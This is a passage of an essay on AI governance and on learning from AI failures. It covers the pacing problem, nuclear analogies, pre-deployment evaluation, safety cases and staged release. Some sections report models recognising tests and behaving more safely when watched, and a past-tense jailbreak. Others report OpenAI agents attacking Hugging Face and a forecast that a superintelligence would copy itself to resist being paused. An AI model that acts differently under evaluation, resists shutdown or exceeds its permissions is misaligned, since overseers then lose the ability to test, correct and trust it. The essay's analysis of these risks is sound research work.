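Laws change much more slowly than AI does under any of these estimates. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, which Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, define as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. For example, the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, with no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added these during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024,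 and those rules began to apply a year later.

The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. The EU has postponed many of them to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Act does show that legislators can adapt a law while they are still writing it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk fields already have rules that apply with or without AI, so a hospital that uses a chatbot must still follow medical law. But few of those rules cover what an AI company does with an unreleased model on its own computers.

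Competition can shorten the time further. Ord's history of the atomic bomb led him to reject leaving most work on AI safety until just before very powerful systems arrive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) explains that Ord thought key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as closely guarded as Los Alamos. The leading team would then have little time for safety research before rivals caught up.

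### Changing or withdrawing a system

Developers can easily withdraw some AI systems. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company could start to remove a version of GPT-4o that flattered users three days after introducing it. By contrast, a carmaker recalling millions of cars with faulty brakes has to persuade the owners to take them to a garage.

Users can become attached to an AI system, which makes it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. This was a mild form of lock-in. If hospitals or banks had rebuilt their work around a model, withdrawing it could do serious harm.

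Nobody can reliably withdraw a model after its developer publishes the weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. Vermeer finds a warning in the history of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. The American government restricted its export on national security grounds, but could not stop the spread of the underlying mathematics or of free programs that used it. American free speech protections also made it doubtful that the government could legally restrict such information. Vermeer advises governments to be wary of any AI policy that depends on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

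Narayanan and Kapoor still favour open models on balance. They argue that open models let more researchers study the risks, give defenders good tools and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. They admit that openness could also make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one were possible. This is an unusually clear example of a precaution against one possible future making another more dangerous.

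Learning after deployment is hardest when a system tries to prevent people from changing it. People could learn from the financial "flash crash" of May 2010 because the automated trading programs that probably contributed to it did not resist being paused, and much of the damage was reversible. American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges cancelled thousands of the most abnormal trades, and regulators later introduced new "circuit breakers" that pause trading when a price moves too far. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to resist being paused and to make sure that little of the damage can be reversed, for example by copying itself to other computers before anyone realises that it needs stopping.

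### Whether institutions respond

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of a good response comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, became the leading company. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the service. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that unsafe companies lost partly because they were unsafe. That is plausible for Cruise and Uber, but the comparison covers only four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, is still in business even though critics have accused it of testing software on its customers.

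In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the same work, Narayanan writes of society's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we’re on track." A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* is less hopeful. It argues, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, that the year's incidents were too ambiguous and too far from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure. AI has not yet had a moment like the bombing of Hiroshima, and the essay argues that waiting for one would be too dangerous.

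Even after Hiroshima, countries were slow to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* notes that they began to do so only many years after the Baruch Plan, following a series of incidents and near misses. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb.

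A focusing event can also lead to less caution. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Americans suddenly took Soviet technology seriously, and a race between the two countries followed. Within a year, Congress had passed a law to spend much more on scientific education. If an AI system built in one country did something alarming, politicians in another might well decide that they needed a better one.

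Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger is particularly high when the competitors are closely matched. The model describes a simplified race, so it does not show that safety research backfires in practice.

Public appeals have had little success so far. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Vermeer writes that the companies promptly ignored it, as did many of the signatories. He attributes the failure to a lack of the kind of agreement about danger that biologists had reached in their own field in 1974. He thinks an incident that made catastrophic risks obvious to the public might change this, if trusted organisations were ready to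 turn the new agreement into rules.

### The dispute over historical analogies

People who think society can learn from AI's failures tend to compare AI with cars or electricity, while those who doubt this often mention the atomic bomb. Dario Amodei recommends a history of the bomb to his staff and, according to Minval Politika, has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilárd.

Vermeer compared AI with four earlier technologies by asking what makes a technology easy or hard to govern:

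| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hard for newcomers to enter | yes | less over time | no | no |
| Physical parts that governments can control | yes | yes | no | yes |

He then described three possible futures. If advanced AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, governments could model their rules on nuclear controls. If it poses little danger, they could leave most decisions to engineers and companies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap, the best model may be genetic engineering, where scientists and public agencies worked out shared rules. He concluded that AI resembles each of these examples in some ways but matches none of them.

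Some entries in the table depend on the date. Vermeer marks the internet as free of serious security risks because he is describing how it began, although Ware had warned about shared computers before the network existed. He marks genetic engineering as having no military use, which he says reflects policy at the time of Asilomar, but the Soviet Union soon used it in a weapons programme. Someone filling in a column for AI today could easily make similar mistakes.

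Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware under state control, while private companies develop AI for almost every purpose and can copy it in seconds. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful. It provides concepts for discussing rivalry between powerful states and examples of approaches that failed, such as the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also shows that governments once seriously discussed ideas as radical as international ownership of a dangerous technology.

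These uses don't require AI to resemble the bomb closely, but predicting that a particular policy will work does. The evidence for such predictions is limited because the world has been through the invention of nuclear weapons only once. Hatz adds that AI is changing so quickly that the most relevant comparison may be out of date before researchers finish studying it.

Rebecca Gibbons (2026) is more critical. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, she objects to how readily American officials compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. The energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and a congressional commission has recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire advanced AI. Gibbons does find one parallel helpful. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm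 millions of people. But a missile destroys its target within about half an hour, whereas a model's users might do damage long after its release. She wants the US government to have more time to deal with such threats, but a race makes that harder.

Narayanan and Kapoor would compare AI accidents with nuclear power instead. Countries raced to build bombs but not reactors, because a country that runs unsafe reactors suffers most of the damage itself. In many places, public reaction to accidents held the industry back. This comparison works best for an AI system that fails where its owner is using it, and less well for an agent that can attack computers in another country, as happened to Hugging Face and the Australian government.

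The historian Adam Tooze (2026) distrusts the habit of comparing AI with past technologies. He writes in *Against historic normalization* that people turn to history when they are uncertain and usually choose stories that end well, such as a nuclear arms race that governments managed to contain. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Wishful thinking may explain why a comparison appeals to people, but it does not show that the comparison is wrong.

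Analogies are least helpful on the most important question here, which is whether people can learn from the failures of a technology that may try to hide its faults. Reactors, cars and asbestos do not do this. Computer security is a closer analogy because attackers study defences and look for ways around them. People in that field have been learning from failures for more than fifty years without solving the problem. They survived each failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people would keep surviving failures with advanced AI.

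### What divides the two sides

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that regulation is slow and that companies in many industries have neglected safety until someone forced them to change. Yudkowsky and Soares also agree that weak systems fail in instructive ways. The two sides disagree mainly about whether those failures show what a much more capable system would do, and whether people could still stop it. The speed of progress matters too, but the pessimistic argument does not depend on it, because even if progress took fifty years, engineers would have only one attempt at the first system that could defeat them.

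In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system does terrible harm by acting against its makers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. The comparison is fair as long as research produces an answer before anyone builds a system that could do such harm.

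They also make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If AI did both, their claim that people with ordinary AI tools can keep control would be much weaker. An AI's success at raising money for charity would not settle the second prediction, because many people give willingly. They make this objection to an earlier experiment in which subjects could donate a £20 bonus.

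The optimists' case would also be stronger if years passed between a new ability appearing in the laboratory and its use for important decisions, or if, in a series of incidents, operators quickly noticed that an agent had exceeded its permissions and easily stopped it. The pessimists' case would be stronger if agents kept working after their operators tried to shut them down, or if a serious kind of failure appeared in capable systems without any milder form in weaker ones. It would also be stronger if investigators discovered by luck that a model that had passed every check had been hiding something.

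A single product should not change anyone's mind much. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say it was strange that interest in their view surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They add that two contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. By the same reasoning, the attack on Hugging Face should not persuade anyone that catastrophe is likely, although it counts against the belief that the danger begins only with deployment.

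Good behaviour is the hardest observation to interpret, because both sides expect to see a lot of it. Testers can get around this by training a hidden fault into a model and asking a separate team to find it. If such teams kept succeeding as models became more capable, that would be good reason to trust the record of failures. A falling success rate from one generation of models to the next would make a clean record weaker evidence of safety.

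## How risks can be looked for before deployment

Companies and governments have to make decisions about AI long before researchers agree on whether a clean record means a system is safe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects builds up slowly. Officials who act early may adopt measures that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected.

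### Acting now or waiting

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new AI system will cause a loss of 100. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 5. Acting now costs 2 and averts half the loss, so the expected cost is

2 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.5

Officials could instead wait until they know whether the danger is real. They would then pay for action only if it was needed, but it would cost 6, because by then more people would depend on the system. If late action averts a share f of the loss, the expected cost of waiting is

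0.05 × (6 + 100 × (1 − f)) = 5.3 − 5f

This is less than 4.5 if f is more than 0.16. Waiting would still be slightly better even if late action cost three times as much as early action and were only a third as effective.

The answer changes if the danger is more likely. At a probability of 20%, acting now has an expected cost of 12, and waiting is better only if late action averts more than 46% of the loss. The example also assumes that officials learn the truth before the loss occurs. If the disaster is the first proof of the danger, late action averts almost none of the loss (f is close to zero), and waiting is a mistake.

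A third option is to pay for a test. Suppose a test costs 0.5 and is always right, so that officials can act early but only when they need to. The expected cost falls to

0.5 + 0.05 × (2 + 50) = 3.1

Real tests make mistakes. If this test gave a false alarm for one in ten harmless systems and missed a share m of the dangerous ones, the expected cost would be 3.29 + 2.4m, so testing would be better than acting at once only if the test missed fewer than about half of the dangerous systems.

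### Testing models

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before anyone puts it to use. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In others, a "red team" searches for ways to make the model misbehave and adapts its attacks to what it finds. In 2025 several companies released new models with added safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

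Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict what a model will do in ordinary use. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Other researchers got around models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

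A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, because its results depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and what access they have. Even thousands of tests without a failure can miss a rare fault, as the rule of three shows.

### A trial with laboratory novices

Leading AI models have outscored experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this ability helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet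 and leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference could have been due to chance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

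So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed the effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%. Still, the results are evidence that a high benchmark score does not translate directly into practical help. The models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

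The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and by then companies had released newer models. Officials cannot learn from these results how much a novice would gain from a model released today. A trial like this is much more informative than a benchmark, but researchers would have to repeat it regularly, and each one takes months.

### Models that recognise tests

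A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from each company, the newest scored highest.

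Those models were answering a direct question, so their answers do not show that they think about tests during ordinary work. Some evidence suggests that they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a model's internal activity suggested it had recognised a test in about 26% of problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) describes tests in which models controlled a simulated robot and received dangerous instructions. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, a test that aroused suspicion half the time would show an unsafe rate of about 31%, while the rate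 in real use could be 39%. But the suspicious episodes may have differed in other ways, and the researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct response to the test might be to refuse, but then followed the dangerous instruction.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In the experiments described in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models very rarely mentioned being tested, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The same paper reports more direct evidence from Anthropic. When the company altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention a test, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases.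 This suggests that awareness of tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

Testers can reduce the problem by making their tests more like real use. They can also alter a model's internal activity, as Anthropic did, but only if the model's developer gives them access to it.

### Thresholds and safety cases

A test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. Many AI companies have therefore promised to add particular safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated such policies. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of OpenAI's policy under which the company would halt development of a model at the "critical" level until its safeguards were good enough. Meta promised not to release models in its "high" category and to stop developing those in its "critical" one.

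A company that fixes a threshold before testing will find it harder to explain away a bad result. But most of these policies do not state how large a risk is acceptable, as rules for aviation and nuclear power often do, and there are no standard outside audits to check that companies comply. Some companies consider only how much a new model adds to the risk from existing ones. If each of ten releases raised the risk by a seemingly acceptable 10%, together they would multiply it by

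1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

Companies can also change their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new policy that dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic did delay training a model that November, but this was a new decision that the old pledge had not required.

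A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For example, a company might argue that its model is safe to release because novices would fail in the laboratory even with its help. A critic could reply that Hong and colleagues tested older models, and that their results do not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. If the company relied on filters instead, it would need evidence of how often users get around them.

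Writing the argument down is useful mainly because other people can then challenge its assumptions. Reviewers of a nuclear plant's safety case could ask whether one flood would disable both backup generators. Similarly, reviewers of an AI company's safety case could ask whether one trick would defeat both the model's training and its filters. However, the company has an interest in reaching a favourable conclusion, and computer scientists cannot yet reliably estimate how likely a model is to avoid a particular kind of harmful behaviour.

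### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Outside evaluators have less reason to favour the company, but they usually depend on it for access. When METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked them to cover only one week. Evaluators also need to be free to reach no conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a model behaved as intended because the model appeared to recognise the test. Declining was probably more useful to the public than giving the model a pass would have been.

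Incident reporting means recording accidents and near misses and sharing the records with others who could have the same problem. It can warn people about further accidents, though it cannot prevent the first. California now has a law on reporting serious AI incidents, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report them too. Both schemes are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

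Dunn's memo about the reactor valve and the early signs of trouble at OpenAI show that a report is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it and can stop the work. Regulators also need to know how much people use a system. Twenty incidents would be alarming in 1,000 uses but might not be in a billion. A rise in reports may just mean that people have become better at reporting.

### Staged release

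A company can also release a model to a small group first and let more people use it as evidence comes in. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 20,000. A release to 1,000 people would probably reveal nothing. A release to 100,000 would lead to about five cases, and a release to 10 million would lead to about 500. A company that stopped after the second stage would prevent nearly all the harm, if it noticed the five cases and worked out what had caused them.

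Staged release works less well for slow harms, because the last stage may begin before the first victims fall ill. Criminals who discover a way to misuse a model also have no reason to reveal it while few people have access. Use inside the company has to be treated as the first stage, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the company had released the models to anyone. Internal tests can stop a release, as they did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but they can also cause damage.

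### Early warning signs and forecasts

Thresholds usually concern abilities that are already dangerous. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find earlier warning signs. Researchers ask experts which advances would lead towards some major change, such as machines that can do every human job. The experts then draw a diagram with an arrow from one advance to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. An advance with arrows to many others is a good one to watch.

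If experts thought, for example, that better long-term memory would help AI systems plan, learn new jobs and work without supervision, a breakthrough in memory would be an important warning sign even if it did no harm. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of current methods but may have no special insight into how to reach human-level AI.

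They call their method a prototype, and it has no record of successful warnings yet. It also depends on people agreeing beforehand what they will do when a warning sign appears. Otherwise they may miss the sign's importance, as OpenAI's leaders did before the Hugging Face attack.

Forecasts can help show how much time is left to prepare. Long-range forecasts have been hard to score, and short-range forecasts about AI have recently tended to underestimate progress. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI has improved faster than many experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts, said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Officials who prepared for the experts' median estimate would have been late. When preparation takes few resources, it makes more sense to be ready by the date at which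 experts see a 10% chance of a dangerous ability, rather than a 50% chance. Future forecasts could still overestimate progress.

Some effects of a new technology depend more on how people behave than on how the machines work, and researchers can study these effects by simulating the technology. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes an online experiment that collected more than 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. In other experiments, people played games with software agents years before such agents were common, and were less willing to cooperate with them than with other people. Similar studies might have revealed some effects of social media before it existed. But people are often wrong about how they will feel even in familiar situations, so their reactions to an imagined technology may be a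 weak guide to how they will use a real one.

### Decisions that are cheap to reverse

All of these methods will miss some dangers. David Collingridge, who described the control dilemma, doubted that better forecasting could solve it. He recommended favoring decisions that are easy to reverse and whose errors can be detected quickly. In the example at the start, this would raise f, the share of the loss that late action can still avert.

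This advice fits fairly well when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can correct a fault for everyone at once. It does not fit well once the model's weights are published, because copies stay in circulation and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards with further training.

By Collingridge's standard, publishing a model's weights may make errors quicker to detect, because more researchers can study the model, but it makes them much harder to reverse. A developer could get some outside scrutiny while errors are still easier to reverse by first offering the model as an online service for several months, giving outside researchers full access, and publishing the weights only if they found nothing serious. The best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, so developers of open models could also learn from problems with similar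 closed models before publishing.

Developers can make a model safer to publish by removing dangerous material from its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later, although it may also remove useful knowledge. Security also matters, because if a thief copied a closed model's weights, the developer could no longer reverse its release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

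Lock-in can also make a model hard to withdraw, and a few models already support services in healthcare, finance and other industries. A hospital can make its decision easier to reverse by testing a second supplier's model, keeping staff who can do the work without AI, and practising the switch. These precautions cost money every year and may look wasteful until the hospital needs them. A second supplier may not be enough, because different companies' models can share weaknesses even when they were developed separately.

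### Preparing for harm

Society can also prepare for harms that nobody manages to prevent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this will become more important because limits on AI models will become harder to enforce. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more organisations can build a model with a given ability, and some will not add safeguards.

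Preparation can be divided into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by not publishing its staff's contact details. It can defend itself by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also place some false documents among the real ones beforehand, to reduce the damage if the criminal still gets in.

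Bengio and colleagues give other examples of resilience. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. Organisations can keep offline backups so that they can rebuild their systems after a cyberattack. These measures work whichever AI model the attacker used, or if they used none, so a backup is worth having even if warnings about AI turn out to be wrong.

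There is little evidence yet about how well resilience measures work against AI in particular. Some can also help attackers, since criminals can use the same programs that engineers use to find security flaws. Individual companies tend to spend too little on resilience because most of the benefit goes to others. The UK AI Security Institute has offered grants of up to £4 million in total for research on protecting society from AI, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion worldwide in 2024. Resilience has other sources of funding, so this comparison exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still very large. Resilience also depends on enough of society surviving to recover, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect if a superintelligent system escapes control.

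### When the alarm is false

In the first example, acting early on 20 separate warnings would cost 40 and prevent an average loss of 50, so it is worthwhile even though, on average, 19 of the 20 precautions would turn out to be unnecessary. If each precaution cost 3 instead of 2, the total would be 60, and officials would do better to ignore all 20 warnings than to act on all of them.

Much of the harm from restricting AI would fall on people who wanted to use it for something good. Bernardi and colleagues note that if a company stops its model from discussing virology to hinder terrorists, students and scientists who study diseases lose its help too. Each false alarm may also make people less willing to believe the next warning, and a rule that a government adopts in a hurry may remain in force long after anyone thinks it is useful.

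Collingridge's remedy therefore applies to precautions as well as to technologies. A legislature can add a sunset clause, so that a law expires unless legislators renew it, and a company can restrict a new ability for six months instead of removing it permanently. But companies can easily abandon a reversible precaution under pressure from competitors, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Flexible rules also still need enforcement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in 2024. They broadly agreed that whether AI law remains useful will depend more on how well authorities enforce it than on its technical details. Hardly any of the experts worked in industry, so companies might disagree.
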